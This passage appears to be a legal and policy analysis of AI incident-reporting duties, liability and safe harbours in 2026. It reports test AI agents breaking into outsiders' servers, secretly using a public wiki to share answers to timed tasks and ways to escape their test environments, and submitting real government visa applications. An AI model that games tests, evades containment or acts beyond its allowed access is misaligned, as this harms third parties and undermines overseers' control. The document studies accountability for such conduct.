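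An executive who hid an AI agent's break-in from a federal investigation could face the same obstruction charge. The charge of concealing a felony would be harder to prove, because there may be no felony if nobody intended the access. Security staff could conclude from Sullivan's case that it is safer not to find out about such break-ins. A company must keep relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but no general rule requires it to create them.

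### Duties to report

No general American law required the laboratories to announce what their AI agents had done. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that existing disclosure duties cover particular kinds of harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. These state laws mostly put the duty on the organisation that held the data, which cannot give notice if it never detected the intruder.

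California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Merken and Scarcella put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. The law doesn't exclude testing in general, but it requires certain kinds of harm. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. So does harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold.

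SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It reasonably exempts evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, since their purpose is to find it. The exemption wouldn't help OpenAI much, because its hacking tests were not designed to make AI agents deceive OpenAI. However, the state would still have to show the higher catastrophic risk.

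New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but its definition of a reportable incident closely follows California's. A break-in during a test would probably not be reportable in either state unless it injured somebody or came close to a catastrophe.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, has much larger penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, such as one to shut down a model. But it defines a covered incident as one "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware reports that the sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill, but notes that an identical attack would not appear to trigger its emergency powers. A prosecutor might argue that a test is no longer structured once the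 AI agents have left it. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment" but doesn't define other structured testing.

Even without the exclusion, the bill would not cover every test. It applies to companies that make the technology available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a model that a company never releases might fall outside it. It also exempts non-commercial use, which would probably leave out a public institute like AISI. The bill would exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests, so a victim who hadn't noticed a break-in might not learn of it even after the developer reported it.

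Under these laws, a laboratory that never looks has nothing to report and can't be fined for not reporting, because the deadline in SB 53 runs from discovery and the one in Lieu's bill runs from the day the company "becomes aware". This weakness bears directly on Arlen's argument, since a reporting duty on its own makes discovery more burdensome. Such a duty needs to come with a requirement to monitor, or at least to keep records that somebody else can examine. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, extending reporting to training, evaluation and internal use, and covering near misses as well as actual harm.

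The European Union has a stricter reporting duty. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe ones within two. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI points out that European rules still don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

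The White House has asked for more than American law requires. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after the practice version failed to load. President Trump's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). This was the task force's first action (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

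A task force statement does not create a legal duty, however, and the detailed practices that federal agencies published a few days later were voluntary. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding at the end of November how, when and what to report.

### What the laboratories did in 2026

Anthropic's behaviour in July is hard to reconcile with Arlen's argument. No law required it to search 141,006 runs. It began the search two days after OpenAI's announcement, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified the victims on 27 July. Two of them had noticed nothing, and by contacting them Anthropic alerted possible claimants and gave them much of the evidence for a claim. In October it disclosed the visa applications and several other unintended actions, so it had evidently kept looking.

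Anthropic may have had selfish reasons too. Irregular had run tests for OpenAI in the same environment, so the open connection might have become public anyway. The known damage was small for a company of Anthropic's size, and the disclosure let Anthropic list how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. These reasons don't make the search less useful to the victims, but they suggest that a company might behave differently if a discovery could cost it billions.

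Events before July seem closer to Arlen's account. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months. Matias and Zhang (2026) observe in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. But fear of liability is not the only explanation, because Anthropic thought its test network was closed, and people rarely search for break-ins they believe are impossible.

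OpenAI's record fits the theory better. From 24 May its AI agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it to swap answers to timed tasks and ways to escape their test environments. According to a timeline reconstructed by outside researchers and reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), a moderator began deleting the posts in June. On 21 June somebody using OpenAI's office network visited the site, and the AI agents stopped editing the next day.

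OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, after the researchers published their findings and Reuters reported on it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. According to Nolan, OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. Representative Pat Ryan said he and a colleague had asked OpenAI about similar incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and that it had refused to answer.

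OpenAI says it treated the wiki incident as a research matter. It had traditionally described misaligned behaviour in research publications, whereas the Hugging Face incident was a security breach and went through the usual process for one. This is plausible, because AI agents posting on an openly editable wiki look more like spammers than hackers. In September the company promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

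Still, the choice of category happened to suit OpenAI's legal interests. Hugging Face had already published its own account of the attack and contacted the FBI, so OpenAI could not expect that break-in to stay secret, but hardly anyone was watching the wiki. If OpenAI's staff found the posts on 21 June, they knew three weeks before the attack that the company's AI agents were using outsiders' websites without permission and sharing ways to escape. Hugging Face's lawyers would want to prove that, since it would make the July attack more foreseeable. No public evidence shows that OpenAI kept quiet for this reason. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in September when it had learned of the activity and why it had not disclosed it.

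The European Commission, by contrast, confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. The report would be good evidence for mandatory reporting if it came before the press coverage, but the Commission would not say when it arrived.

AISI detected its incident within four days and published an account about a week later. It faced the least legal risk because it is a government body, generally immune from prosecution, and had found no harm. This also fits Arlen's argument, but AISI exists to tell the public about AI risks, so it might have been just as open without immunity.

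Lawyers also advise laboratories to create some kinds of evidence. Cohen and colleagues, for example, advise companies to document every decision to remove a safeguard before they make it. But companies write these records themselves, knowing that a court may read them, and can word them to show care, whereas no lawyer drafts an AI agent's transcripts. A company can also ask its lawyers to run an internal investigation, which may make their reports privileged, meaning that opponents cannot normally demand them in court. Privilege makes it safer for a company to investigate but does not require it to tell anyone what it finds. By the end of 1996 at least 18 American states had created a similar privilege for companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that these privileges did not give companies adequate reasons to monitor, investigate and report.

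### Protections for testers

Several existing or proposed protections are meant to let people test systems, or report what they find, without fear of legal consequences. Few would apply when an AI agent harms an outsider.

| Protection | Who benefits | Would it cover an AI agent that harms an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy on security research (2022) | Researchers looking for security flaws in good faith | Probably not |
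| Safe harbour for AI evaluation (proposed in 2024) | Outside evaluators of a developer's model | No |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Companies that share information about threats | Only for the act of sharing |
| Leniency for self-reporting | Companies that report their own crimes | Yes, but only against prosecution |
| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed) | Developers of the most advanced models | Only if the harm is catastrophic |

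In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm. The results must be used mainly to make that type of computer or service safer. The policy doesn't fit OpenAI's case, because the company was testing its own models rather than trying to fix Hugging Face's servers. The policy also protects people who meant to enter the computer, whereas the laboratories' main defence is that they didn't mean to. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop victims from suing.

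The 2024 proposal came from Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers, who worried that developers could ban or sue outsiders for testing their models. They asked developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research or close researchers' accounts over it. Anthropic could make that promise to AISI, but it can't waive the rights of GitHub or of a stranger whose server an AI agent has entered. The proposal would help an honest evaluator who had fallen out with the developer, but that was not the problem in any of the 2026 incidents.

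The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from some lawsuits over monitoring their systems and sharing details of threats. It would let a laboratory warn others about an AI agent's methods, but it would not excuse the attack. It is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. On 12 November Trump's task force discussed how to encourage operators of banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force adopted no rule. Laboratories have more reason to fear liability than those operators, who would mostly be victims.

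### Discounts for companies that report

If a company discovers a break-in that caused $10 million in harm and that nobody else knows about, reporting it costs the company $10 million. If the victim has a one in three chance of tracing the break-in, staying silent has an expected cost of only $3.3 million. For silence to cost as much as reporting, the penalty for an unreported break-in would have to be three times the harm, or $30 million. If companies that reported paid only half the harm, a penalty of one and a half times the harm, or $15 million, would be enough.

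American criminal law already offers larger discounts than that. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a typical convicted company faces a fine of one to two times a base amount. If it reported the crime promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility, the range can fall to between a twentieth and a fifth of the base amount. Since 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division has also promised not to prosecute companies that report voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Those companies must still compensate victims.

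The guidelines give the discount only if the report comes before an imminent threat of disclosure or a government investigation. Anthropic would have a good claim to it. OpenAI's claim would be weaker in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face had gone public and told law enforcement before OpenAI came forward.

But these discounts apply to crimes, and on the known facts the laboratories probably committed none. A 95% discount is worth nothing to a laboratory that doesn't expect a fine. The laboratories do worry about negligence claims, but negligence law has no discount for self-reporting. Congress could attach one to a new civil penalty, and Lieu's bill would do this in part by making voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines.

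### Should laboratories be exempt?

Exempting laboratories from liability would remove their legal reason to hide incidents, but also one of their reasons to prevent them. In the invented campaign, an exempt laboratory would pay $80,000 if it took the precaution and nothing if it skipped it.

Illinois SB 3444 would relieve developers of liability for causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill and Anthropic opposes it, with one of its executives calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". None of the known break-ins came close to these thresholds. Because the bill would leave laboratories liable for a break-in that caused $10 million in property damage but not for one that caused $10 billion, it is hard to defend as a way of encouraging care or honesty.

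Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed giving AI laboratories a "liability exemption — which is what they are asking for", ABC News reported. Several members of Congress want to increase liability instead. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. By Arlen's reasoning, either bill could discourage monitoring unless it treated laboratories more leniently for monitoring and reporting.

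GovAI proposes trialling safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. In American aviation, a pilot who accidentally breaks a flight rule can send a confidential report to NASA within ten days, and the regulator will normally waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar scheme for AI could forgive near misses, such as an AI agent that gets onto the internet and harms nobody, while leaving the laboratory liable to anyone whose systems an agent enters. Forgiving a near miss deprives nobody of compensation, because there is no victim. But the scheme would not encourage a laboratory to report a break-in that the victim had not noticed.
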